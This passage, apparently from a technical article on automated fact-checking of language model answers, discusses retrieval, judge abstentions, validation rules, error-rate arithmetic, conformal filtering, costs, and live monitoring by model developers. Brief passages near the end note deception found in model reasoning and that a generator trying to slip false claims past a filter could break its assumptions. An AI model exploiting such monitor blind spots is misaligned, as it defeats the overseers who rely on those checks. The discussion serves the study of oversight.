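Checking some claims requires facts from several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France." One passage names Mira as the founder, a second gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may miss it.

A *single-pass* checker searches once, with the claim as the query, and sends the results to the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues compared this with four designs that can search again. In the simplest, the *gate*, a model reads the retrieved passages and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it identifies the missing fact, such as which country Alder is in, and the checker searches for that. The *ledger* writes up to three questions before searching and follows up on any that remain unanswered. The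 *dependency controller* puts its questions in order, so that it finds out who founded Acme before searching for that person's birthplace. The *tool agent* chooses its own actions, such as searching, reading more of a document or reranking, until it decides to stop or reaches a limit.

### Reaching a verdict, and when to abstain

In Pavlíček and colleagues' checker, the judge marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. It also writes a justification and gives an overall verdict.

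A judge should abstain when the passages neither support nor refute a claim, even if the claim sounds plausible. It should still give a verdict when the passages imply the answer without stating it. For instance, Curie's prize share of 1/1 is enough to refute the claim about Debierne. People disagree about how far such inferences should go.

Asking for degrees of confidence reveals borderline cases. Ullrich and colleagues' judge rates each possible label from 1 to 5, and a standard formula, softmax, converts the ratings into probabilities. Ratings of 2 for supported, 5 for refuted, 4 for conflicting evidence and 2 for not enough evidence become about 3, 68, 25 and 3 percent. A developer can then set a threshold for human review. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a review, a claim with more than a 5 percent chance of being false should go to a person. This works only if the probabilities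 are roughly right, and Ullrich and colleagues describe theirs as merely emulated.

The "conflicting evidence" label, which AVeriTeC uses for claims with evidence on both sides or with cherry-picked facts, has proved especially hard to assign correctly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on either this label or "not enough evidence".

Some checkers also run *validation rules*, which are automatic checks on the judge's reply. For example, a rule may require a judge that labels a claim "supported" to have marked at least one passage as supporting it. If a verdict breaks a rule, the checker changes it to "not enough evidence".

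This went wrong with one of Pavlíček and colleagues' test claims, which states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The checker retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough evidence".

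The final verdict was wrong even though the search found the evidence and the judge interpreted it correctly. Without the rule, the result would have been worse, because the checker would have passed a false claim. But a better rule would have used the judge's marks on the passages, which pointed to the right answer.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

To find out how often such failures happen, Pavlíček and colleagues checked 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims people wrote to fool automated checkers. They ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on all 293 claims under two conditions.

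In the easy condition, the collections contained only evidence that human annotators had selected. There were 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate set of one to ten questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. In the hard condition, the checker had to search all of Wikipedia or the full web archive for the claim.

In the easy condition, a single hybrid search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so the remaining errors must come from something other than retrieval. We can't conclude much about the search method from this result, because a search of only 46 passages is very unlikely to miss relevant ones.

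Of the 78 errors, 62 were on claims with evidence, and the judge had all the evidence in 56 of those. The most common mistake was to abstain. The checker returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained in 15 of these 33 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that a validation rule overturned.

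Many of the judge's abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof. A passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not count this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. A film can be both, so this abstention is reasonable, and FEVER's annotators applied the same standard to Shakira's nationality. Other abstentions are harder to defend, such as when the judge failed to divide one number by another to check a percentage, or declined to refute a story that its evidence traced to a satirical website.

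The table shows what the validation rules did to the judge's verdicts in the easy condition.

| Rule | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supported or refuted verdict needs a passage marked the same way | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| If a claim reports what someone said, the evidence must establish who said it and when | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict | 0 | 3 | 2 |
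| A supported verdict needs evidence that covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule about reported speech did the most damage, partly because a list of verbs triggered it. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as reported speech because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 percent. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 percent, though it would have gotten every claim with a different label wrong.

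These losses are less serious for oversight than they look, because the rules can only turn a verdict into an abstention. They can't cause a false claim to be marked as supported, though the extra abstentions take up reviewers' time. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the rules, since a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of little use. They recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, which is how they noticed the problem.

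A larger model doesn't necessarily solve it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. The judges abstained on 8 to 38 percent of the claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the 9-billion-parameter model abstained least. Nobody had confirmed that the evidence was complete, so some of those abstentions may be right. But eight of the ten judges at least once gave a verdict that contradicted all their confident marks on the passages. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the marks matched the correct label.

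Commercial chatbots show a similar gap between noticing an error and answering correctly. Stanford HAI's researchers slightly altered some of their news questions to include a false detail. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80 percent of these falsehoods in its reasoning, but gave the right final answer only 55 percent of the time. A supervisor who reads only the final label would miss many errors that the model had noticed.

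### When the evidence is hard to find

Searching the full collections lowered the single-pass checker's accuracy by 17 to 29 percentage points. None of the more elaborate search methods made up the loss. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy in the easy and hard conditions.

| Search method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81% → 62% | 74% → 57% | 65% → 36% | About 1 |
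| Gate | 81% → 65% | 69% → 56% | 65% → 34% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 81% → 63% | 70% → 57% | 64% → 37% | About 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80% → 66% | 67% → 52% | 65% → 42% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

The dependency controller had already fallen 14 to 23 points behind single pass in the easy condition, often because one of its many steps produced an invalid reply. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't run it in the hard condition.

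On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from claims that annotators had labelled "not enough evidence". The single-pass checker was right on 49 of these 65 claims in the easy condition and only 14 in the hard one. It did about as well as before on claims labelled supported or refuted, so missing evidence explains little of the drop. In the small collections, most of the "not enough evidence" claims had no passage on their subject, so abstaining was easy. With all of Wikipedia available, the search found related pages and the judge usually reached a verdict from them. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence justified those verdicts, so the annotators may have been wrong in some cases. But if the judge was treating related text as proof, the checker would be passing claims that it should have sent to a person.

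The AVeriTeC claims suffered more from failed searches. Every cited page reached the judge for only 6 of the 99 claims with such pages. The evidence also changed form, from short answers written by annotators to the raw text of web pages, so the size of the archive isn't the only reason for the 29-point fall. Across all three datasets, the single-pass checker made these errors on claims that had evidence:

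| Where the annotators' evidence was | Errors, easy condition | Errors, hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| With the judge, who gave the wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| The checker failed to finish | 4 | 2 |

For AVeriTeC in the hard condition, evidence counts as delivered in the table if the judge received any passage from each cited page, even if that passage wasn't the relevant one. Some of those 20 errors may therefore also be search failures.

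Single pass gave the judge complete evidence for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims, leaving 19 for which repeated searching could have helped. But the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. The tool agent did worse, passing complete evidence to the judge for only 85 Wikipedia claims. It had found complete evidence for 98, but searching longer gave it more chances to drop a useful passage.

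The small differences in accuracy between methods mean little. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran single pass a second time in the hard condition, the judge received the same request for 292 of 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy moved by two to five points, depending on the dataset. In a later run designed to reduce this variation, the gate gained one to four points over single pass, still far less than the loss. On 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims, the tool agent made almost nine model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points below single pass, with a 95 percent interval from 5.2 points below to 2.1 above.

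This is good evidence that extra searching didn't help this checker on Wikipedia claims. The evidence is weaker for AVeriTeC, where the agent scored six points higher on a sample of only 100 claims. All the searching also relied on one small model, and the researchers had used the original 293 claims while developing the system.

Testing only the judging step would have missed most of this. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on extracting claims, finding evidence and judging the claims. They also found that accuracy at judging claims differed considerably from performance across the whole process.

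### Reading whole documents

Huang and colleagues got a more encouraging result with DeepFact-Eval, an agent that checks research reports written by AI. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, then writes several search queries, retrieves documents through Google and has a model summarise each one. A summary may leave out the detail needed to judge the claim, so the agent also writes specific questions for each document and extracts the answers. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again until it runs out of budget.

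Huang and colleagues tested it on 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1. "Unsupported" here includes claims with inconclusive evidence.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
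| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | 68.3% | 99.2% | 66.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points. SAFE judges claims from short search engine snippets, and the evidence for a research claim rarely fits in one. When such checkers find no evidence, they often default to "unsupported", which is why SAFE rejected most of the true claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, instead accepted almost any claim with sources on the same topic.

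The figures also imply that SAFE wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported claims, DeepFact-Eval slightly more, and GPT-Researcher over 70 percent. DeepFact-Eval was therefore more accurate than SAFE because it recognised more of the true claims, which saves reviewers a great deal of work, and not because it let fewer errors through.

The benchmark may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts settled the labels over several rounds, revising their judgements after reading verdicts from three AI agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. But DeepFact-Eval also scored 84.6 percent on SciFact and 82.0 percent on Factcheck-Bench, two datasets made by other researchers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on those labels.

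This doesn't contradict Pavlíček and colleagues. A FEVER claim often depends on one or two Wikipedia sentences, which a single search usually finds, while the evidence for a research claim may be spread through a long paper. Pavlíček and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, who found that a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims.

The models differed too. A search agent has to plan, notice what is missing and keep track of what it has read, and a model with 9 billion parameters may do this badly. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy ranged from 72.5 percent with Qwen3-32B, an open model, to 87.2 percent with GPT-5.

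"More search" also meant different things in different studies. Pavlíček and colleagues' methods mostly issued further queries, and their judge never saw more than eight passages, while DeepFact-Eval goes back into each document with specific questions. Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy, which fits what Pavlíček and colleagues found. Closer reading may matter more than additional searches, although comparing whole systems can't show how much each part contributes. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim, or about a fifth of that when it checks ten related claims together.

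### Claims too new for settled evidence

All these tests assume that the evidence exists somewhere. For a claim about something that happened this morning, it may not.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model identified an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

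Once the fact-checks were online, many answers improved, often citing Full Fact's article. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine, although Grok and another Gemini model found and used the fact-check. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

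Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Most involved images or videos, which a checker of written claims wouldn't examine. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and supplied links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. By then Full Fact's articles were available to search, so Google's retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before publication.

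The chatbots did much better on ordinary news. In Stanford HAI's test, the best of them correctly answered over 95 percent of multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, though accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when they had to answer in their own words. More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or relied on a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always took the right answer from it.

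So a claim's age matters less than whether someone reliable has already published the answer. The BBC questions had published answers from the start. Full Fact's questions concerned rumours that its reporters were still investigating, and until they published their findings, a search might return mainly the rumours themselves. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots sometimes seemed to treat a claim as reliable because it was repeated often. A judge that counts ten copies of one social media post as ten pieces of evidence would make the same mistake, even if nobody had planted the copies to deceive it.

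Newer chatbots may resist this better. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

A checker can limit the damage by recording when each source appeared and tracing copies back to their origin. If everything it finds comes from the same unverified post, it should abstain and check the claim again later. Old verdicts also need rechecking, because a claim correctly marked as supported last month may be false today. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which followed chatbots' answers to the same questions over ten weeks, found that the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current because they had missed a change to a policy or figure.

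## Turning verdicts into scores, corrections and reviews

The checker outputs a list of claims, each labeled by the judge. A developer comparing two models has to turn that list into a score, while a service that shows answers to users has to decide what to do with a claim marked false. Deciding what to do with false claims is harder, and a checker that is good enough for comparing models may be useless for it.

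### Scoring one answer

The simplest score is factual precision, *P* = *S*/*T*, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of extracted claims. The seven-claim split of the Curie answer scores 6/7, or 0.86.

Even precision depends on how the developer treats abstentions. If the judge can't confirm that Becquerel shared the 1903 prize, precision falls to 5/7 (0.71) when abstentions count against the answer and to 5/6 (0.83) when the developer leaves them out. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a checker of the same name, counts claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence as unsupported. It drops claims that the judge calls unverifiable, such as an opinion that the splitter should have left out.

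Because precision ignores omissions, SAFE's developers combined it with recall, the share of the wanted facts that an answer supplies. Nobody has a full list of the wanted facts, so the developer picks a number *K* of supported claims that would make a complete answer:

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

With *K* = 10, the Curie answer has a recall of 6/10, or 0.60, and an F1@10 of 0.71. The table shows how various edits would affect its score.

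| Version of the answer | Supported / all claims | F1@5 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, with one false claim | 6/7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Final clause deleted | 5/5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Final clause corrected: Curie won the 1911 prize alone | 7/7 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Four more true facts and a second error added | 10/12 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ten claims like "1867 is a year" added | 16/17 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

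F1@*K* favors cautious answers when *K* is small. At *K* = 5, deleting the claim about the second Nobel Prize gives the same score as describing the prize correctly. Longer answers do better as *K* grows, and at *K* = 10 an answer with two errors beats a shorter one with none. The padded answer scores highest at *K* = 10 because filler raises both precision and recall. F1@*K* is a reasonable compromise for comparing models that write in similar ways, but a supervisor who relied on it could see the score rise while the number of false claims doubled.

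Wan and colleagues also object to how developers choose *K*. They often use the median or maximum number of claims that their own checker extracts from a sample of answers, so a splitter that produces more claims also raises the standard for a complete answer. Wan and colleagues instead had annotators determine how many claims a splitter should extract from each answer, which they call *K*′, and replaced recall with

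*R* = 2/(1 + e^(*γ*|*S* − *K*′|)),

where *γ* sets how steep the penalty is. This equals 1 when *S* matches *K*′ and falls equally on either side. With *γ* = 0.1 and *K*′ = 10, both 6 and 14 supported claims give 0.80.

The new formula penalises a splitter that repeats itself, but it needs a person to annotate every answer. It also doesn't measure what the generator omits, since *K*′ counts only what the answer contains, and deleting the second Nobel Prize from the answer would lower *K*′ too.

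### Error rates for claims and for whole answers

Precision averaged over many answers gives a claim-level error rate. The response-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one false claim, is usually much higher. If each claim is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains an error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that fewer than 1 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in five areas, including law and tax, when the model could browse. A long answer could still easily contain a mistake. If 1 percent of claims are wrong, 5 percent of five-claim answers contain an error, as do 18 percent of 20-claim answers and 39 percent of 50-claim answers.

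OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both kinds of rate. A grading model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75 percent of the time. OpenAI published these results for models with browsing enabled:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
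|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the first two columns, the claim rate counts both minor and major errors, while the answer rate counts only major ones. An average gpt-5-thinking answer had about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 29 percent of such answers would contain at least one error, but only 4.8 percent contained a major one. Many of the errors were probably minor, and errors probably also cluster, since one misinterpreted question may lead to several wrong facts in the same answer. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

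From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, answers with major errors fell by 78 percent and incorrect claims by 65 percent. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, individual claims improved more than whole answers did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 tending to make more claims per answer.

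Adding claims to an answer can offset much of the benefit of a lower error rate per claim. As a made-up example, suppose the share of false claims falls from 10 to 7.7 percent while the average answer grows from 10 claims to 12. The share of answers with an error then falls only from 65 to 62 percent. Someone looking up one fact is better off, but someone who copies the whole answer into a report is about as likely as before to copy a mistake.

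The GPT-5.5 figures come from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so they describe hard cases and can't be compared directly with the GPT-5 table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports both rates for three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, including one of medical, legal and financial questions. It warns that the values don't reflect ordinary use.

Results also depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with search enabled and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors 30 percent less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking's. But the system card for the same release describes the model as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on representative ChatGPT prompts.

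OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the claim-level rate. It again uses conversations that users had flagged, and measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The second is useful because it tests for a mistake that mattered to someone, but it can't reveal new mistakes. Readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate claims and how much from fewer claims without a claim-level rate or the number of claims per answer.

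OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists a score of 4.2 percent for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears under alignment, and the ratio between the two scores matches the announcement's statement that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities. The benchmark therefore probably doesn't measure errors about the world, so Astra's score shouldn't be confused with the figures above or treated as an update to GPT-5's 4.5 percent.

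Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the 4.2 percent figure changed to 2 percent around the launch and later changed back. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and ordinary variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives barely any detail about the benchmark, not even the number of test items.

### Acting on a verdict

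A score describes a model's answers but doesn't change them, so a checker protects readers only if its verdicts lead to some action on the answers.

The checker could delete the claims that fail. This is simple, but it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. If the checker deleted the Curie answer's statement about the 1903 prize, "eight years later" would seem to count from her birth in 1867.

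Rewriting a claim keeps more of the answer than deleting it. Given the Nobel Prize page, a model could change the ending to say that Curie won the 1911 prize alone. But the checker then has to examine the new sentence too, because a model wrote it. Rewriting also requires evidence of the right answer. After an abstention, there may be nothing to replace the claim with, and the service can only say that the claim is unconfirmed.

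Withholding the whole answer makes sense when one error could do serious harm, as with a drug dose. Otherwise the service can send the suspect claim and the evidence to a person.

The right choice depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. If it catches 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones, it produces 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms. Only 27 percent of its flags are right, even though it judged about 95 percent of all claims correctly.

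This result is good for human review, because someone who reads the 67 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 will find 18 of the 20 errors. Automatic deletion would work poorly, because it would remove 49 true claims along with the 18 false ones. Withholding every answer that contains a flag would be worse. If false alarms are independent, it would block 64 percent of 20-claim answers that are completely correct.

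The next table varies the example. The checker catches 90 percent of false claims in every row.

| False claims per 1,000 | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 2 | 5% | 52 | 3% |

In the last row, the generator makes a tenth as many errors and the checker is no worse, but reviewers find about one real error for every 29 flags they read, so they may well stop reading carefully. A checker therefore has to reduce its false alarms as generators improve, or its warnings will lose their value.

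A service can use different thresholds for different actions. It could mark a claim as unconfirmed even when the reason to doubt it is weak, since a needless mark does little harm, but delete or rewrite the claim only when the evidence clearly contradicts it.

### Filtering to a target error rate

Conformal filtering is a way to choose the threshold for deletion from data. The method uses a confidence score for each claim and aims to leave no false claims in a chosen share of answers, such as 95 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed it for language models in 2024, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a compact statement of their rule. It works as follows:

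1. The developer collects *n* practice answers and splits them into claims. Each claim gets a confidence score and a label, supported or unsupported.
2. For each practice answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim has a score of 0.75, the cut-off must be just above 0.75, even if that also removes some true claims.
3. The developer sorts the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable failure rate.
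4. In each new answer, the filter deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off.

The third step works because, if the new answer comes from the same source as the practice answers, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. With 30 practice answers and *α* = 5 percent, the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, the highest cut-off in the set. A new answer will need a higher cut-off about once in 31 times, so the filter should succeed about 97 percent of the time.

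In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested this on answers that a model wrote after up to three rounds of searching. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and 60 questions from each of three public datasets. They split each set into 30 practice answers and 30 test answers, 100 times in all.

Without filtering, 56 to 76 percent of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95 percent target, filtering raised this to between 95.8 and 97.2 percent. However, the filter kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

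| Dataset | Target | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 95 percent target gave a success rate of 96 percent, but 28 percent of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 90 to 95 percent removed most of the answers that remained at 90 percent, and didn't make the rest more reliable.

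The filter may have deleted so much for two reasons. The experiment used only 30 practice answers, so the single worst one set the cut-off for the 95 percent target. The confidence score is also crude, since it multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest result among the retrieved documents. This measures whether a claim is on topic, not whether it is true. The false claim about Debierne closely resembles any page about the 1911 prize, so it would probably score well. A cut-off high enough to remove it would also remove many true claims. The filter might keep more claims if it used scores from a judge that had read the evidence.

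#### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a filter could meet a 95 percent target by succeeding on 99 percent of easy questions and a much smaller share of medical ones. *Conformal Policy Control* describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that addresses this by calibrating for different groups of prompts.

It also assumes that the practice answers and new answers are exchangeable, meaning roughly that nobody could tell from the data which were which. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ordinary changes that can break this assumption, such as users phrasing questions differently or the developer changing the generator. A supervisor would therefore need fresh practice data for every new model. A generator that was trying to get false claims past the filter would break the assumption deliberately.

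The labels on the practice answers must also be correct. In Rehman and Yeh's experiment, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, using the reference answer and retrieved evidence. "Fully supported" is therefore the tested model's own judgement. If the model labels its own mistakes as supported, the filter's reported figure can be 97 percent when the true figure is lower.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which applies the idea to descriptions of images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those the filter keeps. A 5 percent limit is a weaker guarantee than a 95 percent target for error-free answers, because it allows every 20-claim answer to contain one false claim.

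*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) builds the factuality target into generation instead of deleting claims from a finished text. The method favours complete answers whose claims score well together. It gave more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depended strongly on one another.

### Cost and delay

Wan and colleagues ran several checkers with the same underlying model and counted the tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies charge for. Their 400 test answers averaged 465 words. The third column shows what the tokens would cost at GPT-6 Astra's rates of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The lower figure is the cost if the checker only read tokens, and the higher figure is the cost if it only wrote them, so the true cost is between the two. Neither figure includes search fees.

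| Checker | Tokens per answer | Cost per answer | Average F1@*K*′ (annotators: 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 4,480 | $0.04–0.22 | 0.99 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | $0.06–0.28 | 0.78 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | $0.23–1.14 | 0.90 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | $0.50–2.48 | 0.96 |

FaStfact was almost the cheapest and came closest to the annotators' average score, but its errors largely cancelled out in the average. It scored biographies too high (0.68 against the annotators' 0.52) and open-ended tasks, such as essays and advice, too low (0.77 against 0.89).

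Thorough checking costs far more. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a 20-claim answer would cost about $23, or nearly $5 if it checked related claims together. That might be worth paying to check a research report, but it would be far too expensive for most chatbot questions.

Cheaper designs process claims or sentences in groups. In the method that OpenAI used on public test prompts for GPT-5, o3 lists all the claims in an answer, and other copies of o3 check them in batches of ten. A 20-claim answer needs one run to list the claims and two to check them, although each checking run may search many times. FaStfact also extracts claims from large chunks of text instead of single sentences. Wan and colleagues found that this didn't make the list of claims worse, and that chunks of 28 sentences or more came closest to the annotators' number of claims.

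FaStfact also saves work by skipping some searches, as EAVer does. The splitter labels each claim from memory as it writes it, and it can use hedged labels such as "likely supported" or "unsure". The checker accepts a label without searching only if the label is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. Suppose an answer has 30 sentences and 20 claims, and half the claims meet both conditions. A checker that splits the answer sentence by sentence and searches once per claim needs 50 model calls and 20 searches. FaStfact splits the whole answer in one call and searches for only the 10 remaining claims, so it needs 11 model calls and 10 searches.

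The model's memory can be wrong. If the checker accepted 5 of the 20 false claims in the earlier example from memory, it could catch at most 15, however good its search and judge were. This risk is greatest when the splitter and the generator are the same model. Reviewers also get no source for claims accepted from memory. A developer can estimate how many of these claims are false by searching for evidence on a random sample of them.

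Delay depends on how much of the work runs in parallel. The checker has to split the text before it searches, and search before it judges, but it can process all the claims at once. If splitting takes 3 seconds, and searching and judging together take 5 seconds per claim, a 20-claim answer takes 8 seconds in parallel and 103 seconds one claim at a time. Repeated searches for the same claim add more delay because each has to wait for the previous one.

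Even an 8-second delay is awkward for a chatbot that displays its answer as it writes, because blocking errors means holding the text back until the check is done. The chatbot could instead show the answer immediately and mark doubtful claims afterwards, but some readers will already have acted on them. The delay isn't a problem for an overnight research report, or for one model's output that another model will use later.

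### Measuring models and blocking answers

In its published accounts, OpenAI describes claim checking as a way to measure models. The company's factuality tests use stored conversations or public prompts, and according to the GPT-5.5 card, its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted. None of the factuality results described above involved blocking an answer before it reached a user.

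For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions in live use and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. The classifiers check for misbehaviour, such as exceeding the limits of a task, and don't compare factual claims with evidence.

The GPT-5.2 card describes something closer to factual oversight. Monitors checked the model's reasoning in a large sample of live traffic from a pre-release trial and found deception, defined to include making up facts or citations, in 1.6 percent of it. But this too was a measurement, and a monitor that checks reasoning can catch only the falsehoods that show up there. If a model had learned the false claim that Debierne shared the prize, its reasoning would show no deception. Other developers may run live claim checks without describing them, but nothing in OpenAI's accounts shows that such a system is ready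 for general use.

The costs and false alarms help explain this division. A developer can estimate an error rate from a sample. If 4.8 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain a major error, the sampling margin is only about 1.3 percentage points either way. But to block errors, the developer must check every answer, and every false alarm affects someone.

A checker's mistakes matter less for measurement, but they still distort the result. The checker in the earlier example flags 67 of 1,000 claims, so it would report an error rate of 6.7 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. It would also understate improvements. If a new model halved the true rate to 1 percent, the reported rate would fall only to about 5.9 percent.

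A developer who knows how often the checker catches false claims (*c*) and wrongly flags true ones (*f*) can correct the reported rate *m*:

true error rate = (*m* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

In this example, the formula gives an error rate of (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. When errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to the assumed share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags. If the developer believed that share was 6 percent instead of 5, the formula would give 0.8 percent.

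## Comparing the checker with human fact-checkers

Developers usually measure a checker's error rates by asking people to label the same claims. But people make mistakes too, and they may have looked at different evidence from the checker, so the measured error rates depend on who labeled the claims and what they could see.

### What an agreement figure means

Raw agreement is the share of claims that two raters label the same way. It can look high when most claims are supported. Suppose a person and a checker each label 100 claims:

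| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 85 | 5 |
| Person: unsupported | 5 | 5 |

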